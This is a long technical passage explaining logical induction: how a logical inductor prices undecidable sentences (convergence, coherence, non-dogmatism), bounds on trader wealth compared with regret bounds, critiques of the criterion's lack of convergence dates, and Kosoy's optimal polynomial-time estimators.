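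## What can be learned about sentences that no proof ever settles?

The theorems about calibration, bias and frequencies compare a reasoner's probabilities with outcomes, so they only cover decidable sentences, which can be proved or disproved. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, is undecidable from his other four postulates. It is true of a flat plane and false in hyperbolic geometry, where the other four still hold. If a forecaster works from those four and gives the fifth a probability of 70 percent, there is no outcome to compare that probability with.

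Most mathematicians think that Peano arithmetic either is or isn't consistent, so a forecast about it would be right or wrong, but the proofs never show which. A logical inductor still has to set prices for such sentences, and traders can exploit some of those prices without ever learning whether the sentences are true.

### Buying low and selling high

The price of every sentence converges, whether or not a proof ever settles it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit

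$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi)$$

exists for each sentence φ. Suppose it didn't. Then for some price p and some margin ε, the price of φ would fall below p − ε infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often. With p at 40 cents and ε at 10 cents, a trader could buy a share below 30 cents, sell it above 50, and repeat.

The trader in the proof never holds more than one share, which limits its possible losses. If it instead bought one share every day the price was low, and the price stayed low for 10 days, then for 100, then for 1,000, it would profit on each batch but risk more on the next. Its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't exploit the market. The trader also trades gradually, to satisfy the continuity rule. It starts buying when the price drops below 35 cents and reaches a full share at 30, then starts selling when the price rises above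 45 cents and has sold everything at 50.

Each share costs this trader at most 35 cents and brings in at least 45. If S is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its value in every world is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,S - p = 0.05\,S - 0.40$$

dollars. A full swing of the price adds at least 2 to S, so after 100 swings the trader is at least 9.60 dollars ahead. It never risks more than 40 cents. The deductive process plays no part in the argument, because the reasoner's own later price takes the place of the answer. (Some rival proposals go further and let bets pay out on later opinions.)

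Other sensible-looking reasoners lack this stability. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers one that starts with computable, coherent probabilities and does a Bayesian update on each theorem it learns. Suppose it gives A even odds, and gives B a 50 percent chance if A is true. Learning that A implies B then eliminates half of A's probability, and the odds of A fall to 1 to 2. After three such theorems the odds are 1 to 8, or 11 percent. Learning that C implies A has the opposite effect, and six theorems of that kind could bring the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

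These theorems don't have to be relevant to A. Any sentence implies a theorem, so B can be any theorem the reasoner hasn't recognized yet. There will always be more of these, because no program can separate the theorems from the sentences the theory refutes. Someone who chooses the order of the theorems can therefore push the probability up and down forever. By contrast, a logical inductor's prices converge for every deductive process, whatever order the theorems arrive in.

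### Logical relations between open questions

Convergence alone would allow the price of an undecidable sentence U to settle at 80 cents and that of "not U" at 70. Traders rule this out too. By a result that Gaifman proved in 1964, the limiting prices form a proper probability distribution over complete ways of answering every question without contradicting the theory, provided that they meet three conditions:

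- Every theorem has probability 1.
- Every sentence that the theory refutes has probability 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's limiting prices meet all three conditions, a property they call *limit coherence*. The last condition matters most here because it constrains sentences that may never be settled. Suppose the theory has proved that A and B exclude each other, and that the prices have converged to 30 cents for A, 25 for B and 45 for "A or B". A trader sells one share each of A and B for a total of 55 cents and buys a share of "A or B" for 45. If A or B is true, the trader receives a dollar and owes a dollar, and if neither is true, it receives and owes nothing. It therefore keeps 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade the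 next day.

The limiting prices of U and "not U" add up to 1, and two sentences that are provably equivalent have the same limit. If the theory proves that U implies V, then V's limit is at least as high as U's. For instance, Peano arithmetic can prove that if ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic. An inductor over Peano arithmetic may therefore end up with 60 percent for the consistency of Peano arithmetic and 40 percent for that of ZFC, but not the reverse.

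These relations also hold approximately before the limit. The prices of the three possible outputs of prg add up to about 1 long before the program finishes, and the same can happen with undecidable sentences. If a fast program can list groups of sentences, and the theory proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true, the prices of the nth group add up to nearly 1 on day n for large n, even if the theory never settles any of the sentences individually. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true. The inductor's prices for each group come to add up to about 3, while new proofs keep shifting the individual prices.

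### One share each time the price halves

A reasoner could satisfy every condition so far and still become certain that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. The theory doesn't refute that claim, so a limiting probability of 1 would be coherent. The theorem of *non-dogmatism* rules this out by showing that a sentence's limiting probability is above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it.

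In the proof, a trader buys one share of U when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The table shows the trader's position in dollars if it pays the full price each time.

| Purchase | Price paid | Total spent | Value if U is false | Value if U is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | +0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | −0.750 | +1.250 |
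| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 | +2.125 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.999 | +9.001 |

The trader never spends more than a dollar in total. If the price went to zero, the number of shares the trader owns would grow without limit, and since no proof ever refutes U, there would always be a plausible world in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader would then exploit the market, so the price can't go to zero. If the price settles at 4 cents, the trader stops after four purchases, with a possible gain of about 3 dollars. The same argument, with the trader selling shares instead of buying them, shows that the price of an unprovable sentence can't go to 1.

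The argument doesn't apply to false sentences that the theory can refute. Once a refutation of U appears, shares in U are worthless in every plausible world, so their price can fall to zero without giving anyone an unlimited gain.

How far from zero does the price have to stay? Write κ(φ) for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0, every sentence that the theory doesn't refute satisfies

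$$P_\infty(\phi) \ge C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}.$$

For a sentence that takes 100 bits to describe, this bound is C times about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which is indistinguishable from zero in practice. Still, simple sentences have a higher guaranteed minimum than complicated ones.

A stronger version, *uniform non-dogmatism*, covers infinite lists of axioms, such as those of ZFC. If a program can list the sentences, and together they don't contradict the theory, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that a logical inductor's limiting probability of the first n all being true is at least ε for every n. By contrast, if a reasoner gave each axiom of ZFC an independent probability of one half, the probability that the first 100 all hold would be about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the probability that all of them hold would be zero.

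Non-dogmatism also explains why no one can compute how long a logical inductor takes to assign theorems prices near 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any ε > 0, a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search succeeds. If it isn't, the price converges to something below 1, so for some ε it eventually falls below 1 − ε after the calculated day, which shows that φ has no proof. This procedure would decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible.

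### Undecidable sentences as data

A positive limiting probability matters when someone later adds a sentence as an assumption. To condition on ψ, a reasoner divides the probability of "φ and ψ" by the probability of ψ. In the limit, this division would be undefined if the probability of ψ went to zero.

On early days, dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ can give absurd results. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices on day 17 are 12 cents and 1 cent, so the conditional probability would be 1,200 percent. They cap it at 100 percent. With this cap, a logical inductor's conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. This also holds when assumptions are added day by day, if a fast program can list them. One could even start with no axioms and get an inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on its axioms.

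Some sentences are undecidable because they are about something the axioms don't cover. For example, let $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be new true-or-false symbols that appear in none of the axioms and could stand for the readings of an instrument. No proof from the axioms settles any of them, but someone may observe the first hundred and want to predict the next.

Suppose the first observations are all "true". Uniform non-dogmatism covers the list of claims "$b_1$", "$b_1$ and $b_2$", and so on, which means their limiting probabilities never fall below some ε. The probability that the first n symbols are all true is the product of n conditional probabilities, one for each symbol given the ones before it. If ε is 0.001, at most 65 of these can be 0.9 or lower, however long the sequence continues, because 66 would push the product below 0.001. The reasoner therefore learns the pattern even though the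 axioms imply nothing about it.

The general result compares these predictions with the *universal semimeasure* M, the standard model of ideal prediction in Solomonoff's theory. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer. M(σ) is the probability that its output begins with the string σ, so strings that a short program can print get a high value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0 and every finite string σ,

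$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma),$$

where $P_\infty(\sigma)$ is the limiting probability that the first symbols follow the pattern σ. Under logarithmic loss, the total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of its probability. The limiting prices therefore lose at most ln(1/C) more than M on any string. If C were 0.001, the difference would be at most 6.9 units in total, whether the string had a hundred bits or a billion. M in turn does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant. But this describes the prices after unlimited thinking time, and the prices on any particular day may be much worse.

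The reverse inequality fails for every constant, so the limiting prices do better than M on some strings. One example is a sequence of labels for programs. A program that halts and prints 1 must get the label 1, one that halts and prints 0 must get the label 0, and any other program can get either. A program can list these requirements as it discovers them, so the inductor gives a positive probability to all of them being met. M gives this probability zero. If M gave it a positive probability, a program could compute a correct label for every program by a majority vote among strings to which M gives high probability, and a variant of the halting argument shows that this is impossible. For similar reasons, M gives probability zero to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic holding together, so conditioning M on them one at a time may go wrong.

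In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the blogger cousin_it (2018) suggested a different way to apply Solomonoff's theory. Number all sentences, and tell the predictor that bit N is 1 when a proof of sentence N appears and 0 when a refutation does. cousin_it retracted the post after the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that nobody had proved the predictor would learn general relations between bits. Wei Dai added that a short program could search all proofs up to some enormous length and toss a coin for every other sentence. This program would fit all the data anyone could ever supply, but its answers for U and "not U" would be separate coin tosses.

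Garrabrant described another problem in the same discussion. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1 and no program can predict the odd-numbered ones. We add a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly but sometimes gives the next even bit a 90 percent chance of being 0. Each time it does this, its weight falls tenfold relative to a rival that gave 1 a probability of 100 percent. But if the rival gives each odd bit a 50 percent chance of being 1, the hypothesis regains a factor of 16 over the next four odd bits, and it can then distort the predictor's forecast for an even bit again. In a logical inductor, a trader that predicts only the even bits can profit from each of these errors, and the inductor learns the pattern.

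### Programs that never halt

Provability induction leads to the right prices for programs that halt or provably run forever. The remaining programs run forever, but the theory doesn't prove that they do. If q is one of these programs, the theory neither proves nor refutes "q halts", so by non-dogmatism the limiting price of this sentence is above zero, and the reasoner never becomes certain that q runs forever.

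It does stop expecting q to halt within any time it can specify. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let $q_1, q_2, \dots$ be a list of programs that never halt, which a fast program can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$P_n(\text{“}q_n \text{ halts within } f(n) \text{ steps”}) \to 0.$$

The list may repeat a single program q, and f(n) may be Ack(n, n). The proof is that each of these sentences is false and can be refuted by running the program for f(n) steps and recording that it hasn't stopped, so provability induction applies to the sequence.

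So the price of "q halts" may stay at 5 cents forever while the price of "q halts within Ack(n, n) steps" goes to zero. These prices are coherent because in some plausible worlds "q halts" is true but "q halts within k steps" is false for k = 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. No proof from the axioms rules out these worlds. Logicians interpret them as containing *non-standard numbers*, which are larger than all the ordinary ones, and in these worlds q halts after a non-standard number of steps.

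The same split occurs for the claim that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction. For every computable f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. The claim that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If a stronger theory such as ZFC is free of contradiction, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic also assigns prices approaching 1 to the length-limited claims about that theory.

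### Checking every instance of a general claim

The claim that the program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input is true but unprovable, though each of its instances is provable. Many people would want a reasoner to become certain of the general claim as it verifies more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement *Gaifman inductivity*, after Gaifman's 1964 paper. Logical inductors don't meet it. The probability they assign to each instance goes to 1, but their limiting probability for the general claim is below 1 because the theory doesn't prove it.

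Traders keep the price of the general claim from converging to 1, which would mean certainty. If it did, a trader could sell one share at 50 cents, another at 75 cents, another at 87.5 cents and so on, risking at most a dollar in total and gaining without limit in a world where the claim is false. Such a world always remains plausible, because all the instances can be true in it while the general claim is false.

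A better criterion couldn't simply add the missing requirement. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x", where a program can check each instance, as in Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y", also with a checkable condition, as in the twin prime conjecture that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied both kinds of sentence in a technical report written after a July 2013 workshop. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a computable reasoner has some plausible coherence properties and its probabilities converge to 1 on true Π1 sentences, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

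A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Let Z be the sentence "for every k, the price of Z is below 1/k dollars on infinitely many days". This is a Π2 sentence, since it claims that for every k and every day m, there is a later day when the price of Z is below 1/k dollars. Suppose the reasoner's prices are computable and converge, their limits satisfy the basic relations between sentences, and the price of every true Π1 sentence goes to 1.

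1. If Z is false, then for some k and m, the price of Z is at least 1/k on every day from m on.
2. That fact is a true Π1 sentence, so its price goes to 1.
3. It implies "not Z", so the price of Z goes to 0. But by step 1 the price never falls below 1/k after day m, which is a contradiction.
4. Therefore Z is true. Its price converges and falls below every 1/k, so it goes to 0.

The reasoner is dogmatic because it becomes certain that a true sentence is false, although a theory with true axioms never refutes that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from Sawin and Demski's result that no set of beliefs that is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and at least weakly coherent has a computable approximation. The distribution that Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013 has many attractive properties, including Gaifman inductivity, but no program can approximate it.

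By contrast, a logical inductor's theory doesn't refute Z, so the limiting price of Z stays above zero even though Z is false. From some day on, the price never falls below a certain positive amount. The negation of Z is a true Π1 sentence, but the theory can't prove it, and the inductor never becomes certain of it. Remaining computable and open-minded requires permanent doubt about some true general claims.

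### How much is left open?

Some critics object that these results establish very little, because provability induction, calibration and the learning of frequencies all concern decidable sentences. For a single undecidable sentence with no useful relation to others, the theorems exclude limits of 0 and 1, but they don't favor 1 percent over 99 percent. In the critics' view, logical induction is meant both to predict the results of computations that take too long to run and to judge mathematical claims that no known procedure can check, and it succeeds only at the first.

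They also think it uses too little evidence for the second. All its evidence comes from the proofs of one formal system, whereas mathematicians have other reasons to believe a conjecture. Verified instances can't help in the limit either, because each provable instance has a limiting probability of 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

The second job may be unnecessary. cousin_it dismisses many undecidable sentences as "basically hallucinations" whose probabilities nobody needs. Cryptography offers a more careful argument. Whether a code is secure for keys of every length may be undecidable, but a user only needs to know whether some program of limited size can break, within a few years, keys of the length actually used. A very long computation could answer that. The critics therefore suggest opening the market in a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that the sentence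 is decidable. They hope such a reasoner could have computable convergence times. The impossibility proof for logical inductors doesn't rule this out, since a search for a proof or refutation of a decidable sentence always ends.

The drawback of the restriction is that the market would have no price for many true claims that a program halts until the program had stopped, whereas a logical inductor prices them from the start. Such claims are provable, but usually nobody can show in advance that a proof will settle them.

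Another argument for pricing general claims is that they speed up calculation. Someone who knows that n objects have n! orderings can calculate the number for 100 objects with 99 multiplications, instead of counting about $10^{158}$ orderings. The critics can reply that every instance of this rule is decidable. A trader can also apply an unproved rule to one instance after another, and if the rule keeps working, the inductor's prices for the instances will come to reflect it. This is how the inductor learns that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 without being sure of the general claim. Good predictions about computations don't seem to require an accurate probability for the general rule.

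Convergence, coherence, non-dogmatism and the results about conditioning hold for all sentences, so the complaint that only decidable sentences benefit is too broad. Persistence of knowledge and preemptive learning, which relate today's prices to later ones, also hold for all sentences. But these theorems can't supply a reason to believe an undecidable sentence rather than its negation. The limiting price works like a Bayesian's prior. It has to fit with the other prices and leave room for new axioms or observations, and within those limits its value depends on how the inductor was built. For example, one inductor could settle at 5 percent for the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and another at 95 percent. Both would satisfy the criterion equally well, and no later proof in Peano arithmetic would support either price over the other.

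## How close is resistance to exploitation to a regret bound?

A regret bound puts a number on how much more a learner can lose than the best expert. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, for example, an exponential-weights learner loses at most about 34 units more. The logical induction criterion doesn't supply such a number. It requires that an efficiently computable trader with limited losses also have limited gains, but the limit on gains could be ten dollars or ten trillion. However, LIA, the logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, resembles an exponential-weights learner, and its construction limits each trader's gains to an amount we can calculate.

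### Setting prices against a mixture of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues build LIA from a list of traders, one for each pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each trader runs its program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy in that time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader doesn't trade. The list includes every efficiently computable trader, and trader k joins the market on day k.

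Budgeter, the routine that keeps a trader's possible losses within a fixed budget, then makes a copy of each trader for every budget of b dollars, where b is a positive integer. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$. A second routine, TradingFirm, multiplies each copy's orders by its weight and adds the results. The sum is infinite, but a program can still write it down because only n traders are active on day n, and beyond a certain size the budget no longer affects a trader's orders.

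A third routine, MarketMaker, looks for prices at which this mixture can't make money. Suppose the mixture has only two copies, which trade on a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, the copy with weight 1/4 orders 0.9 − p shares and the copy with weight 1/8 orders 0.3 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4. After weighting, each order comes to 0.05 shares, so they cancel. This price is the weighted average of the two copies' estimates, 0.9 and 0.3, much like the prediction of an exponential-weights learner.

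With many sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of others, so MarketMaker needs a more general method. We can define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the mixture would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the mixture buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so none of its trades can make a profit.

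These prices may not be rational, so on day n MarketMaker tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds one close enough that the mixture gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all days, the mixture therefore gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 dollar.

### A limit on every trader's wealth

Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient trader exploits LIA. They don't state a limit on individual traders' gains, but one follows from their lemmas about the three routines. In some world that is still plausible, let the wealth of a copy with budget b be b dollars plus its gains so far.

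1. The weighted budgets of all the copies add up to 2 dollars, since $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$.
2. MarketMaker keeps the mixture's total gain below 1 dollar, so the copies' weighted wealth always adds up to less than 3 dollars.
3. Budgeter keeps every copy's wealth at zero or above, so no single copy's weighted wealth can reach 3 dollars either.

Dividing by the weight gives, for every day and every plausible world,

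$$\text{wealth of trader } k \text{ with budget } b \;<\; 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

The trader's gain is also below this limit, which is 6,144 dollars for trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that could never lose its whole budget, so the limit applies directly to any such trader.

This limit need not hold for other logical inductors. Suppose we reset LIA's price for "1 + 1 = 2" to 50 cents on 100 days after its proof. The result is still a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether they satisfy the definition. But a trader that bets half its wealth on the sentence on each of those days grows by 50 percent a day and ends with about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times its original wealth. For a trader further down the list, a longer run of such days would have the same effect.

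### From purchases to dates

Suppose trader 10 has a dollar and follows the cycle of buying a theorem, waiting for its proof and collecting the payout, staking half its wealth each time. At 90 cents a share, the stake grows by a ninth, so the trader's wealth grows by about 5.6 percent per cycle. It can make at most 161 purchases at this price, because the 162nd would take its wealth to about 6,370 dollars in worlds where the sentence is true. (The mixture also contains copies of trader 10 with larger budgets. Including them in the calculation reduces the maximum to 148.)

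The next table gives the maximum for three prices, using the limit of 6,144 dollars. The trader starts on day 10 and buys again as soon as it receives its payout. The last two columns show the first day it could no longer buy on these terms, so the price must have risen by then.

| Price | Growth per cycle | Most purchases | If each proof takes one day | If sentence n is proved on day 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
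| 50 cents | 50% | 21 | Day 31 | Day 21 million |
| 90 cents | 5.6% | 161 | Day 171 | Day $10 \times 2^{161}$, about $3 \times 10^{49}$ |
| 99 cents | 0.5% | 1,731 | Day 1,741 | About day $10^{522}$ |

Delays affect how long the purchases take, but not how many the trader can make. If sentence n gets its proof on day $2^n$, the trader can still make at most 161 purchases at 90 cents, but the corresponding day number is an exponential tower of 161 twos with a 10 at the top.

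### What the limit doesn't count

Suppose again that sentence n gets its proof on day 2n. Trader 10 buys a theorem on day 1,280 and can't collect until day 2,560. Before then, 1,279 more theorems come up, and the inductor may price all of them at 90 cents. Even if the trader spreads its stake over many of these theorems, it earns only a ninth of that stake. The limit on wealth therefore measures how often the trader can reinvest its money, not how many sentences have the wrong price.

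Regret includes the loss on every one of those sentences. At a price of 90 cents, the inductor loses 0.01 more per day in squared error than an expert who always says "true". The limit alone would allow this to continue until about day $3 \times 10^{49}$, and regret would grow in proportion to time until then.

The limit is more useful when answers arrive quickly. Recall the trader that tests for bias by buying $\varepsilon w_j$ shares of the j-th selected sentence for every dollar of its wealth. Suppose each selected sentence is settled, and the trader can tell how, before the next one comes up. If the selected sentences have total weight S and average bias B, the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least $\varepsilon S(-B - \varepsilon)$. Combining this with the limit for a budget of 1 dollar gives

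$$-BS \;<\; \frac{\ln\!\left(3 \cdot 2^{k+1}\right)}{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon S.$$

The left side is the total amount by which the selected sentences are underpriced. The right side has the same form as the exponential-weights bound, $\ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$. In each bound, the first term is larger when the trader or expert starts with less weight, and the second grows with the number of predictions.

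For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the average underpricing over 1,000 selected sentences is below 19 cents, and over 100,000 it is below 10.1 cents. A tighter guarantee needs a smaller ε, which means a different trader with its own place on the list, whereas we can simply choose an ordinary learner's learning rate. S counts only predictions whose answers arrive before the next selected prediction. If answer n arrives at time 2n, a million days contain only about 20 such predictions. The right side is then about 89, but 20 sentences can't be underpriced by more than 20 dollars in total, so the bound rules nothing out.

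### Finite errors when every outcome is revealed

Ordinary online learning also has guarantees that depend on a hypothesis's place in a list. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, considers a learner that answers an endless series of yes-or-no questions and sees the right answer after each prediction. The true hypothesis belongs to a known class and is fixed in advance. Lu asks when the learner can keep its total errors within a finite limit that may depend on the true hypothesis but not on the order of the questions.

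The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of errors that an adversary can force on the best possible learner for that class. Lu proves that a finite limit on errors for each hypothesis is possible exactly when the class is a countable union of classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ with finite Littlestone dimensions. Every list of computer programs qualifies, since each program can form its own class of dimension zero. The class of all rules of the form "answer yes if x is at least c", where c can be any real number, does not qualify, because any deterministic learner will make infinitely many errors for some c and some sequence of questions.

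Lu's algorithm runs the best learner for each class separately. In each round, it follows the learner with the smallest sum of past errors and place on the list, where the place acts as a handicap much like EvOp's. Suppose the true hypothesis is in class k, which has dimension $d_k$. That class's learner never has a sum above $d_k + k$, so the algorithm follows only the first $d_k + k$ learners. It drops each of them after at most $d_k + k$ errors, so it makes at most $(d_k + k)^2$ errors in total. If each class contains one hypothesis and the tenth is true, the algorithm makes at most 100 errors.

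When no hypothesis is exactly right, Lu's bound on regret against any hypothesis in class n grows like $(\sqrt{d_n} + \log n)\sqrt{T}$, up to further logarithmic factors. For a fixed hypothesis, this is an ordinary regret bound with a constant that depends on which class the hypothesis is in.

Like the limit on wealth, Lu's limit on the number of errors doesn't determine when they happen, because Nature can postpone the question that exposes a wrong hypothesis. But the learner sees the correction immediately after each error. If the answer to question n came on day 2n, a learner that adopted a wrong hypothesis on day 1,000 could answer another 1,000 questions wrongly before it saw the first correction. The number of errors would then depend on the delays as well as on the hypothesis.

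### No computable date for all theorems

A better construction could not supply dates for all theorems at once. By the earlier argument from non-dogmatism, no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which a logical inductor's price for it stays close to 1.

This is compatible with the limit on wealth. Suppose trader 10 stakes half its free money on a single theorem whenever the price is 90 cents. Once the theorem has a proof, every purchase pays off at once, so the price can be that low on at most 161 further days. To find a date after which the price stays higher, we would need to know when the proof arrives, and no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which its proof will have arrived. We would also need to know when those days of low prices occur, and the limit would allow the last one to come a trillion days after the one before it.

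The result doesn't rule out a useful rate for a particular sequence of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between an inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge, but leave it as an open problem. They don't give LIA a definite running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the routines list traders and rational numbers.

### Are guarantees without dates worth having?

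*Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper* is a forum discussion of an essay by Rob, who posts as IAFF User 240. Rob mainly objects that the criterion covers whether a trader can profit forever, but not how soon the inductor corrects the prices that the trader profits from. Each theorem about logical inductors relies on particular traders, and by any given day only finitely many traders have joined LIA's mixture. So nobody can tell from the criterion which of the properties in these theorems hold on that day.

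Rob imagines a version of LIA that stops adding traders after some astronomically large number. The theorems in the paper would no longer follow, but nobody alive today would live long enough to see its prices differ from LIA's. He also compares LIA with a program that searches for the root of an equation by trying all rational numbers in arbitrary order. Both that program and Newton's method get arbitrarily close to the root, but only Newton's method is useful.

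Vanessa Kosoy defends the paper in the same discussion. She had already argued in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) that its principles apply well beyond logic. She sees LIA as an existence proof that one algorithm can have all these properties at once, with speed left for later work. Many results in theoretical computer science are of this kind. She also doesn't think one date could cover all patterns, because two models that first disagree on day one billion look identical until then. In reply to Rob's thought experiment, she says that a version with only N traders would keep its guarantees against those N. For instance, provability induction for one sequence and one margin ε needs only one trader.

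Another participant, Alex, finds the lack of dates more serious than Kosoy does. He points out that no program can calculate how long to run a logical inductor to get within a given distance of a sentence's limiting probability. If one could, we could estimate every limit to within 0.4 and sort sentences by whether the estimate was above one half. This would separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, which no program can do. The problem affects any computable method whose probabilities go to 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, not just LIA. Kosoy answers that she cares more about forecasting than about formal logic, but Rob thinks that forecasters need dates even more.

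Another reply in the thread comes closest to describing the limit on wealth. Its author agrees that no single day can be late enough for all traders, because a trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 sentences is true and nothing distinguishes them, so each costs about a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right one can multiply its wealth about a thousandfold, no matter how late it trades. The author suggests bounding how much each trader can ever gain, just as learning theorists bound the number of mistakes rather than when they occur, and notes that LIA already has such a bound. Kosoy describes a similar bound for her own forecasting method, in which a trader with less initial weight can win more before the forecaster catches up.

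The strength of these bounds depends on the order of the traders. If shorter programs come first, a program of 1,000 bits comes after about $2^{1000}$ others. With LIA's weights, the limit then allows it more than $10^{302}$ purchases at 90 cents. Kosoy suggests giving each trader a weight of $2^{-L}$, where L is the length of its program in bits. The same program could then make at most about 12,850 such purchases, and each additional bit would allow about 13 more. These weights also offset the advantage of the trader with the hidden fact. Picking out one sentence in 1,024 adds ten bits to its program, which divides its weight by 1,024, the same factor by which the fact multiplies its wealth.

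Rob accepts that a version of LIA with a good ordering might work well, but he argues that its success would then come from the ordering and that the criterion would do little to explain it. The example of the reset prices supports his argument, because if we know only that a market is a logical inductor, we can't infer anything about its prices tomorrow.

Even a good ordering wouldn't make LIA practical, because the search for fixed points is very slow. Still, LIA's method of combining bets has led to ordinary regret bounds. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces such bounds for bandit problems and reinforcement learning. The algorithm behind the upper bound computes its beliefs in a way similar to logical induction and then acts on them. In these problems, though, the learner gets feedback as it acts and doesn't have to wait for a proof.

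## What other standards of success have been proposed?

The logical induction criterion can be met using whatever feedback the deductive process supplies, and it sets no limit on how long good predictions will take. Other standards assume a different source of feedback, which allows them to give stronger guarantees or cover questions that proofs never settle.

### Practice questions that come with answers

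*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet. A car with the license plate number 7614829 drives past two friends, and one offers the other odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. The second friend can check mentally that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it's prime by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, to about 24 percent. At these odds, a one-dollar bet would gain about $1.60 on average. The friend accepts and loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

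The estimate of 24 percent was still a good one, because the same method would do well on other license plates. Kosoy therefore judges a method by its average error over a distribution of questions. For each level of difficulty k, let $D_k$ be a distribution over questions, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every rival program Q that also runs in polynomial time,

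$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. This resembles a regret bound, but an average over random questions of one difficulty replaces the sum over rounds.

A computer can quickly test whether a license plate number is prime, so Kosoy's formal example instead uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that any exist. They can hide a yes-or-no property of the input so well that no fast program can guess it from the output noticeably more than half the time. If the function never gives two inputs the same output, the output determines the hidden property, yet Kosoy proves that a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal. The squared error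 of that estimate is 0.25. If another fast program's estimates had an average squared error of 0.24, answering "yes" with the probability it gives would be right at least 51 percent of the time, which contradicts the assumption that the property is hidden.

A learner can produce its own feedback for this problem without reversing the function. It picks a random input, then computes both the output, which is the question, and the hidden property, which is the answer. Kosoy calls a problem *samplable* if a fast program can generate questions together with answers, or at least with unbiased estimates of the answers. Her estimator tries every program up to some length l on $l^4$ practice questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With l = 10, it tries up to 2,047 programs on 10,000 questions. She proves this method is optimal, though with an error term that shrinks more slowly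 than ε(k) above.

The optimal-estimator standard doesn't work for the $10^k$-th digit of pi, because there is only one such question for each k. Suppose one constant estimator gives "the digit is a 7" probability 1 and another gives it probability 0. For every k, one of them has no error, so an optimal estimator's error would have to be negligible for every k, which rules out an estimate of 10 percent. No known program can compute the digit in time polynomial in k, so there may be no optimal estimator. The two constant estimators have the same advantage as the gamblers in the repeated-coin environment. Kosoy uses a general form of this argument to show that some problems have no optimal estimator.

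Choosing a random position between $10^k$ and $10^{k+1}$ removes the difficulty. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, the two rivals have average errors of 0.9 and 0.1, while a constant estimate of 10 percent has an average error of 0.09.

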